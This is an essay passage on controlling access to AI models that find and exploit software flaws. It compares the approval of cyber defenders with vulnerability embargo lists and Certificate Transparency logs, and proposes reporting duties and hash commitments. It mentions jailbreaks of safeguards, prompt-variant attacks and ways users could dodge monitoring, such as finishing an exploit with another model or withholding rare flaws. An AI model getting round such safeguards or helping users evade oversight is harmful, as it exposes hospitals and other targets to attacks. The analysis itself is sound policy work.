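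When the embargo ends, the reporter has to post enough detail on a public list for everyone else to fix the flaw. Until 2023, reporters also had to publish within seven days any exploit they had shared. Solar Designer, the pseudonymous maintainer of the linux-distros list, relaxed that rule in *linux-distros list policy and Linux kernel, again* (2023), and now lets reporters withhold exploits but encourages them to publish within 30 days. Reporters can set the delay by estimating how long someone else would need to write the same exploit.

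Openwall also warns that it may publish the private messages themselves, although technical problems have so far kept it from doing so routinely. Solar Designer has suggested on the oss-sec mailing list that people wrongly assume the private list will stay private permanently.

### Keeping leaks small

| | MAPP | Xen list | linux-distros |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members | Makers of defensive security products | Hosts, vendors, distributors and large users of Xen | Operating system distributors |
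| What they receive | Detection guidance, sometimes a proof of concept | Description and patches | The reporter's account, sometimes with an exploit |
| Usual warning | 6 hours to 5 days | Two working weeks | Up to 14 days |
| Stated response to a leak | Suspension or expulsion | None | Member must report and investigate it |

None of these schemes can take back a secret once it is shared, so their organizers limit how much a leak can reveal and how long it stays useful. Members learn about particular flaws shortly before everyone else, and Microsoft gives the least detail to the companies it has most reason to worry about. Because the date of public disclosure is already set, a dishonest member knows about a flaw only a few days before most defenders do. After that, anyone who studies the patch, including that member, can still attack people who haven't installed it.

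A short embargo matters more as a group grows. Suppose each of 75 members has a one-in-1,000 chance of leaking a warning, independently of the others. The chance that at least one leaks it is 1 − 0.999^75, or about 7%. That risk might be acceptable for a secret that lasts two weeks, but much less so for one that lasts years.

The organizers can also end an embargo early. If Xen's security team sees attackers using a flaw, it already has a patch or is working on one. Publishing the patch protects people far better than expelling the member who leaked, which protects only future warnings.

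We can't tell from the known cases how often members leak. DPTech's breach was discovered because somebody posted code online. If a member quietly passed a warning to an intelligence agency, the victims might never find out how the attackers learned of the flaw.

### Approved AI users as discoverers

These limits work because someone has already found the flaw and told the people who can fix it. Microsoft knows which flaws it described and to whom. Van Horenbeeck acknowledged that MAPP can't help with a flaw Microsoft doesn't know about.

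Approved users of an AI model choose a program and find new flaws in it, so they are in the position of the person who reports a flaw to Xen rather than the members who hear about it afterward. Xen's security team can ask that person to wait before publishing but admits it can't force them to. Openwall's duties for reporters apply only to those who choose to write to its lists. If a tester tells no one about 60 flaws, none of these rules apply, no publication dates are set, and the maintainers may not know there is anything to patch.

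Microsoft's response to compelled disclosure also wouldn't work well for AI companies. Microsoft can send a company in China a vaguer description of a flaw, six hours ahead. An AI company can't withhold details of a flaw that a customer has just found using its model, unless it hides the model's output. It would have to offer that customer a weaker model or refuse access.

The older schemes can still handle flaws that AI users choose to report. Microsoft scans some open-source code with AI models and reports the flaws it finds through coordinated disclosure, the usual practice of telling maintainers privately before telling the public. OpenAI's kernel findings could reach distributors through linux-distros once the developers had fixes. But distributors who can prepare one update in 14 days may not manage 300 in that time.

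### A duty to report findings

An AI company could try to bring its users' discoveries into this system by making them report what they find. MAPP's reports at ten and 30 days are a modest precedent for setting deadlines. For access to a model that writes exploits, the duty might work as follows:

1. The model confirms a flaw in code the user doesn't maintain, for example by producing an exploit that works in a test environment.
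2. Within seven days, the user reports it to the maintainers and sends the AI company a copy.
3. The maintainers prepare a fix. The details become public after 90 days, or sooner if the fix is ready.
4. The AI company suspends users who miss the deadline, and reports their findings itself where it has a record of them.

This duty would lead honest users to report flaws to maintainers faster. It would probably also change the behavior of some less scrupulous firms, such as a testing company that would otherwise keep a flaw unreported so it could use it on its next few clients. A criminal would ignore the duty, but that would give the AI company a clear reason to close his account.

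A working exploit is a better trigger for starting the seven days than a suspected flaw or a user's confirmation, because software can often detect one. If the period began when the model first identified a possible flaw, maintainers would get thousands of false alarms, and some have already asked Anthropic to slow down. A dishonest user could avoid a period that began only on confirmation by never declaring a flaw confirmed. Even with the exploit trigger, a user could stop just short of a working exploit and finish it with another model.

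Penetration testers also owe their clients confidentiality. A tester should report a flaw in a bank's own login page only to the bank. If the flaw is in an open-source library the bank uses, the contract would have to let the tester tell the library's maintainers without naming the bank.

The publication date is the hardest part to copy. A kernel flaw normally reaches linux-distros with a fix, so a 14-day limit does little harm, but maintainers who receive an AI user's report haven't started on a fix. If they can't keep up, publishing after 90 days would reveal an unpatched flaw to every attacker, while an extension would let a dishonest finder exploit it for longer. AI companies could ease this problem by requiring users to send a tested patch with each report, as OpenAI did with its Linux findings, and by paying for maintainers' time.

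A central service could also combine the reports, so that maintainers don't get reports of the same flaw from 50 customers. But the service would hold details of many unpatched flaws, and a single theft from it could do more damage than a leak from any of the older groups.

### Looking for withheld findings

Microsoft can check a member's 30-day report against the list of flaws it sent out. An AI company has no such list, but it could compare users' reports with its own records of the model's output, provided those records are complete.

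It could also rerun the model on the same code and look for flaws missing from the user's reports. Suppose a user withholds a share w of his findings, and the company's own search turns up m of the flaws he found. If the ones he withholds are no harder to find than the rest, the chance that the company comes across at least one of them is

1 − (1 − w)^m

When m is 20, a user who withholds 10% of his findings has an 88% chance of leaving at least one visible gap. If he withholds only 2%, the chance falls to 33%. In practice the chance would be lower still, because he would report the ordinary flaws and keep the ones he thought nobody else would find.

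A gap in the reports wouldn't prove that a customer had lied. Two runs of the same model on the same code can produce different findings, and an honest user may have dismissed a real flaw as a false alarm. The company could reasonably use gaps to decide whose work to examine more closely, but it would need stronger evidence before accusing anyone of hoarding vulnerabilities.

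## Public certificate logs and private AI usage records

Only the AI company has the records needed to look for findings that approved defenders have withheld. On the web, strangers often catch a CA's mistakes because anyone can look up the certificates it has issued. The argument's third premise is that misconduct by approved defenders would also leave public evidence.

A CA could once sign a false certificate for a bank without leaving a public record, and perhaps only the victims' browsers would ever receive it. In 2011, hackers broke into DigiNotar, a Dutch CA, and used its keys to issue hundreds of false certificates. According to Cloudflare's *Addressing the unauthorized issuance of multiple TLS certificates for 1.1.1.1* (2025), that attack prompted the creation of the public Certificate Transparency (CT) logs.

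### How a certificate gets into a public log

Several independent organizations run logs, including Cloudflare, a company that carries and protects traffic for many websites. When bank.example needs a certificate, the process usually goes like this:

1. The CA sends a draft of the certificate to at least two logs.
2. Each log sends back a signed timestamp. This is the operator's promise to add the certificate to the log within a fixed period, typically a day.
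3. The CA puts the timestamps into the final certificate and gives it to the bank.
4. Each log adds the certificate to its list and signs a short summary of the whole list.
5. A customer's browser looks for the timestamps when it connects to the bank. Many browsers refuse a certificate that lacks them.
6. The bank, or a monitoring service it uses, watches the logs for certificates that name bank.example. If one appears that the bank didn't request, the bank can raise the alarm.

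If an attacker tricks a CA into signing a certificate for the bank, the bank can see it in the logs, unless it was never logged, in which case most customers' browsers will reject it.

A dishonest log operator could still break the promise or delete an entry later, but the signed summary makes this detectable. The summary relies on a hash function, which turns a file of any length into a short, fixed-length value called a hash. Changing one letter of the file gives a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to find two files with the same hash.

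The log arranges its hashes in a Merkle tree. Take a log with eight certificates. It hashes each one, then hashes the results in pairs until a single value remains, the root:

| Level | Hashes |
|---|---|
| Root | h12345678 |
| Halves | h1234, h5678 |
| Pairs | h12, h34, h56, h78 |
| Single certificates | h1, h2, h3, h4, h5, h6, h7, h8 |

Here h34 is the hash of h3 and h4 joined together, and so on up the tree. The operator signs the root. To prove that the third certificate is in the log, the operator supplies three hashes: h4, h12 and h5678. Anyone who has the certificate can then check the claim:

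1. Hash the certificate to get h3.
2. Join h3 and h4 and hash them to get h34.
3. Join h12 and h34 and hash them to get h1234.
4. Join h1234 and h5678 and hash them. The result should equal the signed root.

To fake a proof for a certificate that isn't in the log, the operator would have to find false hashes that lead to the same root, which is infeasible. The proof grows by only one hash each time the log doubles in size, so a log of a billion entries needs a proof of about 30 hashes. At the usual 32 bytes per hash, that is less than a kilobyte.

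A similar proof shows that the operator has not removed any certificates. Suppose the log had six certificates yesterday and has eight today. Yesterday's root was the hash of h1234 and h56. The operator supplies h1234, h56 and h78. A checker rebuilds yesterday's root from the first two and today's root from all three. If the operator had since deleted or changed the second certificate, h1234 would be different, and no set of hashes would produce both signed roots.

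An operator could also show one version of the log to the bank and another to everyone else. Each version would have its own signed root, so people could detect this by comparing the roots they received. Browsers mostly rely on the signed timestamps and leave these checks to others.

### Nobody was watching 1.1.1.1

A public log is useful only if somebody reads it. Cloudflare runs a service at the internet address 1.1.1.1 that looks up website addresses for millions of devices. Between February 2024 and August 2025, Fina, a Croatian CA, issued 12 certificates for that address without Cloudflare's permission. All 12 were in public logs, and at least one named a fictional organization, "TEST D.D." Cloudflare learned of them in September 2025, more than 18 months after the first was issued.

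Fina said it had issued the certificates for internal testing and had entered the wrong addresses. It had already revoked nine of the 12 by then, several within minutes, which may have been part of the testing. Another had been valid for more than three months when Fina revoked it.

Cloudflare found no evidence of misuse. An attacker would have needed a certificate's private key, a position between the user and Cloudflare, and a victim whose software trusted Fina. Microsoft's root program included Fina by default, while Apple's, Google's and Mozilla's did not. But Cloudflare also said it probably couldn't see an attack by someone directly between a user and its service, so the lack of evidence is only partly reassuring.

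Cloudflare should have been one of the best readers of these logs, because it runs logs itself and sells a service that warns customers about certificates for their domains. It gave three reasons for missing Fina's certificates. Its system didn't send alerts for certificates that named an IP address rather than a domain. It hadn't filtered its alerts well enough for staff to keep up with them. Because of that noise, it hadn't turned on alerts for all of its own domains.

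Outsiders noticed the certificates first, and one posted about them on the Hacker News forum on September 1. Cloudflare's staff misjudged two reports sent through its vulnerability program over the next two days, then saw a message about the certificates on a public mailing list on September 3. CyberInsider credits the security researcher Youfu Zhang with a public report that day, which counted three certificates. Cloudflare listed nine within 15 minutes of declaring an incident and later found all 12. Microsoft blocked the certificates on the evening of September 3, and Fina had revoked the remaining ones by the next morning.

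The logs went unread for a year and a half, then people outside both companies used them to get the problem fixed in about three days. Cloudflare still called the discovery lucky. Most software that connects to a service like 1.1.1.1 doesn't require certificates to be logged, so these would have worked there even if Fina had left them out of the logs. Later that month, Cloudflare opened a public dashboard for certificate logs.

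### What the AI companies record

An AI company has each approved defender's application and identity checks, and it can store every prompt and answer. In *You have been approved into the Cyber Verification Program!* (2026), an approval email that one member posted online, Anthropic limited the member to the uses described in their application and said it would monitor the account.

Since June 9, Anthropic has kept prompts and answers from its most capable models for 30 days under its *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, even when customers reach the models through another company's cloud. Anthropic says some attacks become visible only across many requests, such as when an attacker sends hundreds of slightly different versions of a prompt in the hope that one gets past the safeguards.

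Automated systems examine this data, and Anthropic's staff can't read it by default. A small group of approved reviewers can open a conversation in certain circumstances, such as when the automated systems flag it. Anthropic says it records each instance in a tamper-proof log. Eligible customers can get audit logs too. Anyone can check a certificate log with a few hashes, but the public can't read any of Anthropic's logs, so outsiders have to trust Anthropic that they are complete.

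Some businesses object to leaving sensitive prompts with an AI company and ask for zero data retention, which means the company keeps nothing after it answers a request. According to Anthropic's *Covered Models*, the company is offering this to eligible customers for a limited time with its Fable models, which have extra safeguards, but not with its Mythos models, which only approved partners can use. Anthropic is also introducing a system that lets customers keep the monitoring data in cloud storage they control.

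OpenAI lets customers keep more of their data private than Anthropic does, a contrast Axios drew in August in *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026). OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) describes Private Safety Processing, in which software looks for signs of misuse across a customer's related requests. The customer receives the full alert, while OpenAI sees only its category and severity. OpenAI can use that information to decide whether to act against the account, but it can read the prompts only if the customer agrees to share them.

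Approved defenders don't get zero retention automatically, but OpenAI lets GPT-6 Cyber customers use it if they set up Private Safety Processing. So some defenders can apparently search for exploits without OpenAI's staff being able to read what they find.

| Record | Who keeps it | Who can read it |
|---|---|---|
| Issued website certificates | Independent public logs | Anyone |
| Prompts and answers, Anthropic's Mythos models | Anthropic or the cloud provider, normally for 30 days | The customer; automated systems; approved reviewers in some cases |
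| Prompts and answers, OpenAI with zero retention | The customer | The customer; OpenAI gets the type and severity of alerts |

These arrangements protect customers' secrets but leave less evidence when a customer is dishonest. When OpenAI keeps no data, the suspect controls the best record of what happened. Anthropic normally keeps data for 30 days, so if a tester hoards flaws from January to June before being banned, its staff can look up only the last month's findings. Those 30 days are also much shorter than the 90 days maintainers usually get to fix a flaw, so by the time anyone notices that a flaw was never reported, Anthropic may have deleted the conversation in which the model found it.

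### Who has access?

The public can't see the names of most organizations in Project Glasswing. When Anthropic announced the project, it named only 11 of the outside organizations that had access. It described the members it added in June by industry but declined to name them, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026). SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) cites a Financial Times report that NATO and ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, had received access.

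OpenAI named some participants in its cyber defense program in April. VPNCentral's *OpenAI expands cyber defense program with GPT-5.4-Cyber access for trusted organizations* lists 16, including Bank of America, Cisco and Oracle. OpenAI was opening the program to hundreds of teams at the time.

Approval by an AI company is good advertising, so members have a reason to announce it. Cycode, a software security company, published a notice that it had joined Anthropic's verification program. But a dishonest firm could publish the same notice without having joined, and its clients would have no public list to check.

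### Reasons for keeping records private

Much of the secrecy around AI usage records is justified. A bank already shows its certificate to every visitor, so publishing it does the bank little harm, but a security tester's prompts may contain a client's source code, a map of its network and a working exploit for an unpatched flaw. When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April, developers had fully patched fewer than 1% of the potential vulnerabilities it had found. A public log of the model's answers would have revealed the others to attackers.

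Publishing AI usage records could also breach testers' duty of confidentiality to their clients. Even without the prompts, a list of which code each tester examined, and when, could reveal which systems a client was worried about.

Naming the members creates a different risk, because thieves who want an unlocked model would learn which accounts to steal. This is a realistic worry, since most of the misused certificates in the 2017 code-signing study came from stolen keys. Members may also keep records of unpatched flaws, which would make them attractive targets even for thieves who didn't want the model.

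Some of the secrecy came from the partners. Anthropic said they had asked for confidentiality at the outset, according to Becker's Hospital Review. Congressman Josh Gottheimer urged the company to reconsider its nondisclosure agreements, and Anthropic later relaxed the terms so that partners could share important information outside the program. ITPro's *Anthropic lets Glasswing partners publicly share Mythos flaws* suggests that routing everything through Anthropic could have created a bottleneck. Too much secrecy could have hurt defenders here by keeping companies that knew how an attack worked from warning others.

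### An unlogged exploit still works

Even if the AI companies solved all of these problems and opened a public log of exploits, with safe delays and no client names, the log would have no equivalent of the browser checks that make certificate logs so effective. Browser makers can make certificate logs nearly complete by having their software reject certificates that aren't in them, so even a dishonest CA has to log a certificate if it wants the certificate to work in those browsers.

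An attacker loses nothing by leaving his exploit out of the log, because a hospital's server won't check whether the code attacking it was logged. The log would therefore contain findings from honest users and from dishonest users who wanted to look honest. The Fina certificates nearly showed what happens without enforcement. The software most exposed to them didn't require logging, and although Fina logged them anyway, somebody planning an attack would not have.

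A bad certificate also identifies the CA that signed it. Cloudflare could write to Fina eight minutes after declaring an incident because Fina's name was on every certificate. An exploit isn't signed by the person who requested it or the company whose model wrote it. Investigators may work out from a victim's machines how an attack happened and still not know that an approved defender was behind it.

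The AI company might make the connection from its own records. Anthropic found the GTG-1002 espionage campaign by investigating suspicious activity on its service, so private monitoring can work. The public learned of it because Anthropic chose to publish a report. Outsiders would have had no log to check if Anthropic had missed the activity or kept it private.

An AI company could make its log of access grants complete by publishing it and programming its servers to refuse cyber work for any account not listed. But outsiders couldn't easily tell whether the servers did this. Anyone can test a browser by giving it an unlogged certificate, whereas only the company can see which accounts its servers accept. The cloud providers that offer these models, or an auditor with access to the servers, could check instead. They could confirm who had access but not what those people had kept for themselves.

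### What the companies could publish

Publishing a list of approved organizations would be a good first step. The Xen Project names the roughly 75 organizations that receive its early warnings, even though attackers want those warnings too, and Microsoft also names its members. So the danger to members doesn't justify hiding every name, but it may justify hiding some, because a Xen member holds a few secrets for about two weeks, while an AI customer could hold hundreds for much longer. An AI company could name organizations without naming their individual users. It could also leave out a power company or government agency that gave a good reason, but still count it in the total.

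With a roster, a tester's client could check whether the tester was an approved user. Someone who knew that an approved firm was a shell company could also report it. These benefits depend on people reading the list, as the Fina case showed, but a list of a few thousand organizations is much easier to read than the certificate logs.

Counts of grants, refusals and withdrawals would reveal almost nothing about any customer, but the companies don't appear to publish them. The counts would be hard to interpret on their own. A single withdrawal could mean that the company let in one bad user and caught him, or that it let in five and missed four. The figures would be more useful if the company also reported its reasons for each withdrawal, how long the misuse had lasted, and whether its own monitoring or an outside complaint had revealed it.

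Delayed reports can provide more detail. Anthropic promised in April to report publicly within 90 days on what it had learned from Glasswing, and published a first update after 45. Anthropic reported that its own scan of open-source code had found 23,019 suspected flaws of all severities. Of those rated high or critical that reviewers had checked by then, 90.6% were real. Anthropic also set up a dashboard tracking how many flaws it had checked, disclosed and seen fixed.

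The update partly answered earlier criticism in flyingpenguin's *The Boy That Cried Mythos* that the model's 244-page system card contained no count of unknown flaws, no breakdown by severity and no false-positive rate. Anthropic supplied a version of each for its own scan, but only a combined total and a few examples for its partners. Those would not have revealed a partner that had kept 60 flaws to itself.

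### Committing to a secret finding

Cryptography allows a company to commit to a finding publicly without revealing it. The usual method works like this:

1. The finder writes a report on the flaw and adds a long random number to it.
2. He computes the hash of the report and the number together, and publishes only the hash. This is the commitment.
3. After the maintainers fix the flaw, he publishes the report and the number.
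4. Anyone can hash them and check that the result matches the earlier value. If it does, he must have had the report when he published the hash.

Readers can't recover the report from the hash, and the finder can't later substitute a different report, because it would need to have the same hash. The random number, if long, makes even short or predictable reports impractical to guess. Without it, if a standard form allowed only a million plausible combinations of program, file and type of mistake, an attacker could hash all of them in seconds and see which one matched.

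Anthropic did something very similar in April. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) included hashes of reports and exploits for flaws the company couldn't yet discuss. Anthropic promised to replace each hash with a link to the document within 135 days of reporting the flaw. For a flaw reported on the day of the post, the deadline would have been August 20. In July Anthropic was still showing only the hashes.

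The post describes each value as the hash of a document and doesn't mention a random number. Leaving one out would probably matter little for a long exploit, which nobody could guess exactly, but it could matter for a brief report with guessable text. The researchers also acknowledged that the files "could be empty," since the hashes can't be checked until the documents are released.

The list has 15 hashes, including separate ones for the report and the exploit of the same flaw in some cases. Anthropic said it had found thousands of serious flaws. The hashes cover the ones the researchers mentioned in the post, so they can support those claims but are little evidence for the total. They also cover Anthropic's own findings, not its customers'.

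A commitment on a company's own website is also weak because the company can edit the page. Anthropic changed this post two days after publication, though only to update the author list. If a company put its commitments in a public log like the ones for certificates, it couldn't quietly remove an embarrassing one, and the dates would be useful evidence. For example, if a finder committed to a flaw in April and reported it to the maintainers in September, everyone could see the five-month delay once the commitment was opened.

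Commitments could also help when customers keep their own records. The AI company could store a hash of each conversation while the customer stored the text. If the company later investigated the customer, it could ask for the text and use the hash to check that nobody had altered it. The customer might refuse or claim to have lost the files, but either would be a reason to end its access.

An AI company could go further and require its customers to log a commitment for every flaw they find, perhaps as part of a duty to report. A tester who found 60 flaws could still log commitments for only 50, report those 50 on time and open every commitment correctly. The log would prove that he had found the 50 by the dates he claimed and that nobody had deleted an entry, but it would contain no trace of the other ten.

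## Whose interests the gatekeeper serves

People whom a dishonest tester might attack depend on the AI company to investigate him and end his access. The argument's fourth premise is that the company will act in their interest.

### Who pays and who gets hurt

A browser maker that stops trusting a bad CA protects its own users, who might otherwise switch browsers. CAs don't pay Google for a place on Chrome's list, so Google loses no fees by removing one.

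An AI company earns money from the people it vets. OpenAI says individuals must have an eligible paid plan before they can start identity verification for Daybreak. If an approved tester later attacks a hospital, the hospital may not be a customer of the AI company, in which case it can't punish the company by taking its business elsewhere.

| | Root program | AI company |
|---|---|---|
| Income from those it vets | Usually none | Payment for using the model |
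| Who suffers from a bad approval | Its own users, among others | Often people who aren't its customers |
| Who investigates | Root programs, researchers and the CA, largely in public | Mainly the company, in private |
| Whom a scandal embarrasses | Mostly the CA | The customer and the company that approved it |

An example with invented numbers shows how this can distort a decision. Suppose a testing firm pays an AI company $200,000 a year, and each year there is a one-in-1,000 chance that someone at the firm uses the model to do $500 million of damage to hospitals. The expected damage is $500,000 a year. If such an attack would cost the AI company $50 million in lawsuits and lost business, its expected cost is $50,000 a year. The company would profit from approving the firm, even though the expected damage to hospitals is two and a half times the fee.

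The AI company also pays only if somebody traces the attack back to its model. An exploit doesn't show which model wrote it, so suppose the chance of tracing it is one in five. The company's expected cost then falls to $10,000, while the hospitals' stays the same.

A company that cared only about revenue would also make the opposite mistake. It would ignore a volunteer who maintains a widely used library but cannot pay, even though her fixes would protect millions of people. OpenAI's subsidized access and the $100 million Anthropic committed to Project Glasswing suggest that neither company cares only about revenue. Both also have reputations to protect, and Anthropic chose to publish what it knew about the GTG-1002 espionage campaign. But a company that discovers misuse by a customer it approved has to decide whether to reveal its own mistake, and the victims may not know enough to ask.

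### Browser makers have conflicts too

Google also has a stake in its decisions about CAs. It runs its own CA, Google Trust Services, so Chrome's root program judges Google's competitors. Google announced in January 2017 that it would operate its own root certificates. Two months later, Chrome's engineers proposed withdrawing trust from Symantec, then one of the largest CAs. Mozilla has a different conflict, because most of its income comes from Google, which pays to be the default search engine in Firefox.

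These conflicts do less harm than they could because outsiders can check the decisions. Anyone could look up the faulty Symantec certificates that Chrome's engineers complained about. Mozilla discussed the same evidence on a public mailing list and adopted a similar plan. Mozilla, Apple and Microsoft could have kept trusting a competitor if Google had invented a case against it, and they could have explained why. Google also had little to gain from selling certificates, since Let's Encrypt was already giving them away.

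AI companies have a similar conflict of interest, and fewer people can check on it. OpenAI offers Codex Security, a tool that finds vulnerabilities and proposes fixes. OpenAI also decides which security vendors get its more permissive models, and some of those vendors presumably sell competing tools. If OpenAI refused one of them, Anthropic and Google couldn't review the application to see whether the refusal was fair. They also couldn't tell whether OpenAI had approved a doubtful customer because that customer spent a lot.

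The objection is right that browser makers have interests of their own, but the web relies on several gatekeepers with different interests judging the same public evidence. There are also several AI companies, but each sees only its own customers' records.

### Removal from one browser, approval by one company

Root programs are also powerful because a website needs a certificate that works in every major browser. A CA that loses Chrome's trust can sell few certificates, even if every other browser still accepts them. In June 2024 Chrome announced that it would stop trusting new certificates from Entrust, a long-established CA, later that year. Early in 2025 Entrust sold its public certificate business to Sectigo. Symantec had sold its certificate business to DigiCert in 2017, and DigiNotar went bankrupt in 2011, weeks after the public learned about its false certificates.

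The strictest major root program therefore sets the standard for everyone. A lenient program can expose its own users, as Microsoft's did in the Fina case, but it can't make a certificate work in other companies' browsers.

An applicant for AI access needs approval from only one company, so the most lenient seller sets the standard. In 2026, an applicant refused by one company soon had another to try. Within a month of Anthropic announcing Mythos Preview, OpenAI was offering GPT-5.5-Cyber to vetted defenders, and a person familiar with the model said it was roughly on par with Mythos, according to Axios' *OpenAI makes its Mythos rival more widely available to cyber defenders* (2026). Mythos scored slightly higher on one major test.

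An applicant whom every company refuses can still turn to an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. Nobody reviews the user or monitors the prompts, and the developer can't take the model back once people have copied it. In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute estimated that two leading open-weight models trailed the frontier on cyber tasks by four to seven months. Stimson Center's *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026) cites AI researcher Nathan Lambert's estimate that open models in general lag by six to nine months.

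Refusing an attacker is therefore more like delaying him than putting a CA out of business. The delay is valuable if defenders use it to fix flaws. If they fix the flaws the strongest model can find at an optimistic rate of 80% a year, then by the formula used earlier for hoarded exploits, they would fix 42% in four months and 61% in seven. At 20% a year, they would fix only 7% and 12%. Restricting access accomplishes little unless the approved defenders, and the maintainers they report flaws to, work quickly.

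The lag is also an average over test results, so an open-weight model may match the frontier much sooner on some real tasks and much later on others. The gap opens again whenever a stronger closed model comes out.

Honest defenders may find it harder than attackers to switch AI models. A bank may forbid its testers to send its code to an unfamiliar provider, and a security team may have spent months building its tools around one model, while a criminal can use any model he can get to run. Customers who follow the rules are therefore hurt most when an AI company withdraws access. Two withdrawals in the summer of 2026 affected such customers, and neither began with a finding that they had misused anything.

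### The June directive

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, which has the same base model as the restricted Claude Mythos 5, to the public on June 9. Alex Stamos, a former chief security officer at Facebook, explained in *Alex Stamos on Why the US Should Lift Its Fable and Mythos Export Ban* (Hendrix, 2026) that Anthropic had trained Fable to refuse offensive work and had also put a filter in front of it.

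On June 12, the US government sent Anthropic an export-control directive. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company had to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. The directive did not order a general shutdown, as CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* points out, but Anthropic switched both models off for all customers because it saw no other way to be sure of complying. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig advised AI developers to consider whether they needed controls to establish their users' nationality.

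The letter cited national security authorities but gave no details of the concern. Anthropic believed it was about a jailbreak, a way of getting past Fable's safeguards. Amazon, which hosts Anthropic's models, had been testing the filter and had told senior White House officials about a jailbreak that same day, according to the Stimson Center.

Anthropic reviewed a report that it believed was the basis for the directive. According to Anthropic, the technique was essentially to ask Fable to read a particular codebase and fix any flaws, and the demonstration found a few minor, already known vulnerabilities. Anthropic said other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could do the same without a jailbreak.

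Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing the problem down. Stamos, who organized an open letter asking the government to reverse the decision, gave Hendrix a similar but more technical account. He said Amazon's testers got Fable to find individual flaws and write code demonstrating them. They did not get it to do what makes Mythos unusual, which is to search something the size of the Linux kernel for hours and then build complete, working attacks. Stamos may have a business interest in access too, since he is chief product officer at Corridor, an AI security startup.

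Both models were still off on the evening of June 16. Anthropic has since resumed offering Fable and Mythos models. The damage to defenders was probably modest, mainly because Fable had been public for only three days and few organizations could have depended on it yet. Stamos said security teams had hoped to use Fable to automate their operations centers and detect attacks automatically. Anthropic's other models stayed on, so Glasswing members who were still using Mythos Preview presumably kept it.

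Stamos thought losing an established model would be far worse. If the government had forced Anthropic to withdraw Opus 4.8, he said, company systems around the world would have failed, because most companies have no tested way of switching to another model. He repeated advice from Niels Provos, a retired Google security engineer, that companies should keep an open-weight model as a backup. Many would have to choose a Chinese one. On the day of the interview, the Chinese company Z.ai released GLM 5.2, which Stamos said was only a few percentage points behind Opus 4.8 on many coding tasks. Nobody had yet published tests of its security capabilities. The directive was intended to keep a capability away from foreigners, but it also gave them a reason to adopt models that no government can switch off.

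The directive also shows that governments, as well as AI companies, can cut off access. Foreign nationality is a poor guide to who is dangerous. Under the directive's terms, a security engineer at a Canadian hospital had to lose access, while an American criminal did not. A government might seem better placed than a company to protect people at risk because it doesn't sell the model and its citizens can vote it out, though Canadians can't vote out the US government.

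Stamos compared the episode with the grounding of a Boeing aircraft. Boeing knows which written rule the aviation authority is applying and what it must fix before the plane can fly again, but Anthropic had no written standard to meet. Stamos suggested that officials may have been sincerely worried about cybersecurity and misunderstood the evidence, or may have wanted to punish a company they disliked. The Stimson Center notes that the administration had already clashed with Anthropic over military use of its models. Without a public standard, outsiders can't easily tell which explanation is right.

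### The August fault

The second withdrawal began with an error at OpenAI. On August 19, people with access to Daybreak Blue, the lower tier, began reporting on OpenAI's community forum that their access had disappeared. Some had been using it for weeks, and one lost it a day after receiving the welcome email. In *Trusted Access for Cyber disappeared from my account*, the longer of two threads, several said that they had received no warning and that the verification page looked as if they had never applied.

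A notice in the thread then attributed the problem to a technical issue affecting "a limited set of users" and instructed them to look for an email asking them to verify again. Several people reported that this didn't work, including one who failed three times and then couldn't start the process at all. In *Daybreak Blue/TAC access lost due to confirmed technical issue* (2026), another user described being approved for more than a month, losing access through the fault and then getting a message that their identity couldn't be verified or their account was ineligible. OpenAI's support staff told this user they couldn't restore the earlier approval or change the new result.

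OpenAI's policy at the time, according to a version of its help page from about August 20, was that Daybreak verification "does not support retries or appeals." On the same page, OpenAI apologized and called the loss of access its own error, but warned that reapplying did not guarantee approval. Support staff could not override a decision or explain it.

The forum posts give the users' side, and some of those users may have been ineligible. OpenAI wrote that it had corrected an issue in its verification process and removed access from the affected accounts. The fault may have let some people in without a proper check. If so, removing them was reasonable, but OpenAI also needed to separate them from people who had met the requirements all along, and it gave those people no way to show that they qualified.

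By late November OpenAI allowed a second attempt if the verification system offered one, but support staff still couldn't override a refusal or describe the checks behind it. Some of this secrecy makes sense, because a forger who learns why he failed can do better next time. But a human reviewer could reconsider a case without telling the applicant what triggered the refusal. The Xen Project, for example, allows appeals.

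Losing access to Daybreak Blue probably didn't prevent much advanced research, since in OpenAI's own test the tier barely changed how often the model completed advanced requests. The incident is more troubling as evidence about incentives, because OpenAI made the mistake, decided how to correct it and judged the people asking for their access back. A CA in a similar dispute can make its case on public mailing lists, where other root programs will read it, while the forum users could only compare error messages with one another.

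### Who should decide

OpenAI says it wants to take as much discretion as possible out of deciding who gets access. Fouad Matin, a cyber researcher at the company, told reporters in April that nobody should be "picking winners and losers" in cybersecurity (Axios, *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users*, 2026). In *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026), the company says it is neither practical nor appropriate to decide centrally who gets to defend themselves. It wants to use clear criteria, such as identity verification, and to automate the checks over time so that small defenders can qualify as well as large ones.

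Fixed criteria would partly address concerns about conflicts of interest, because staff who apply them have less room to favor a big customer or turn away a competitor. But the criteria a computer can check objectively, mostly identity and account security, don't establish intent. OpenAI relies on much narrower selection for its strongest tools. In September it planned to limit the most advanced cyber features of its Astra model to a small group of testers, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). Automation also applies crude criteria to everyone. For example, Daybreak is unavailable in some regions, so defenders there can't get it regardless of their record.

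Anthropic began by choosing which organizations got access, then widened access in stages. The case for this is that a small group of organizations responsible for critical systems can fix their worst flaws before attackers get similar tools. If open-weight models are four to seven months behind, as calculated above, a head start for the right organizations could prevent a great deal of harm, provided that they patch quickly. But this approach leaves a private company to decide which organizations are the right ones. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect civilian government networks and critical infrastructure, got access to Mythos Preview late. The delay may have had as much to do with the government's poor relations with Anthropic as with Anthropic's choices, but an agency with a public duty to defend others still had to wait while private companies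 used the model.

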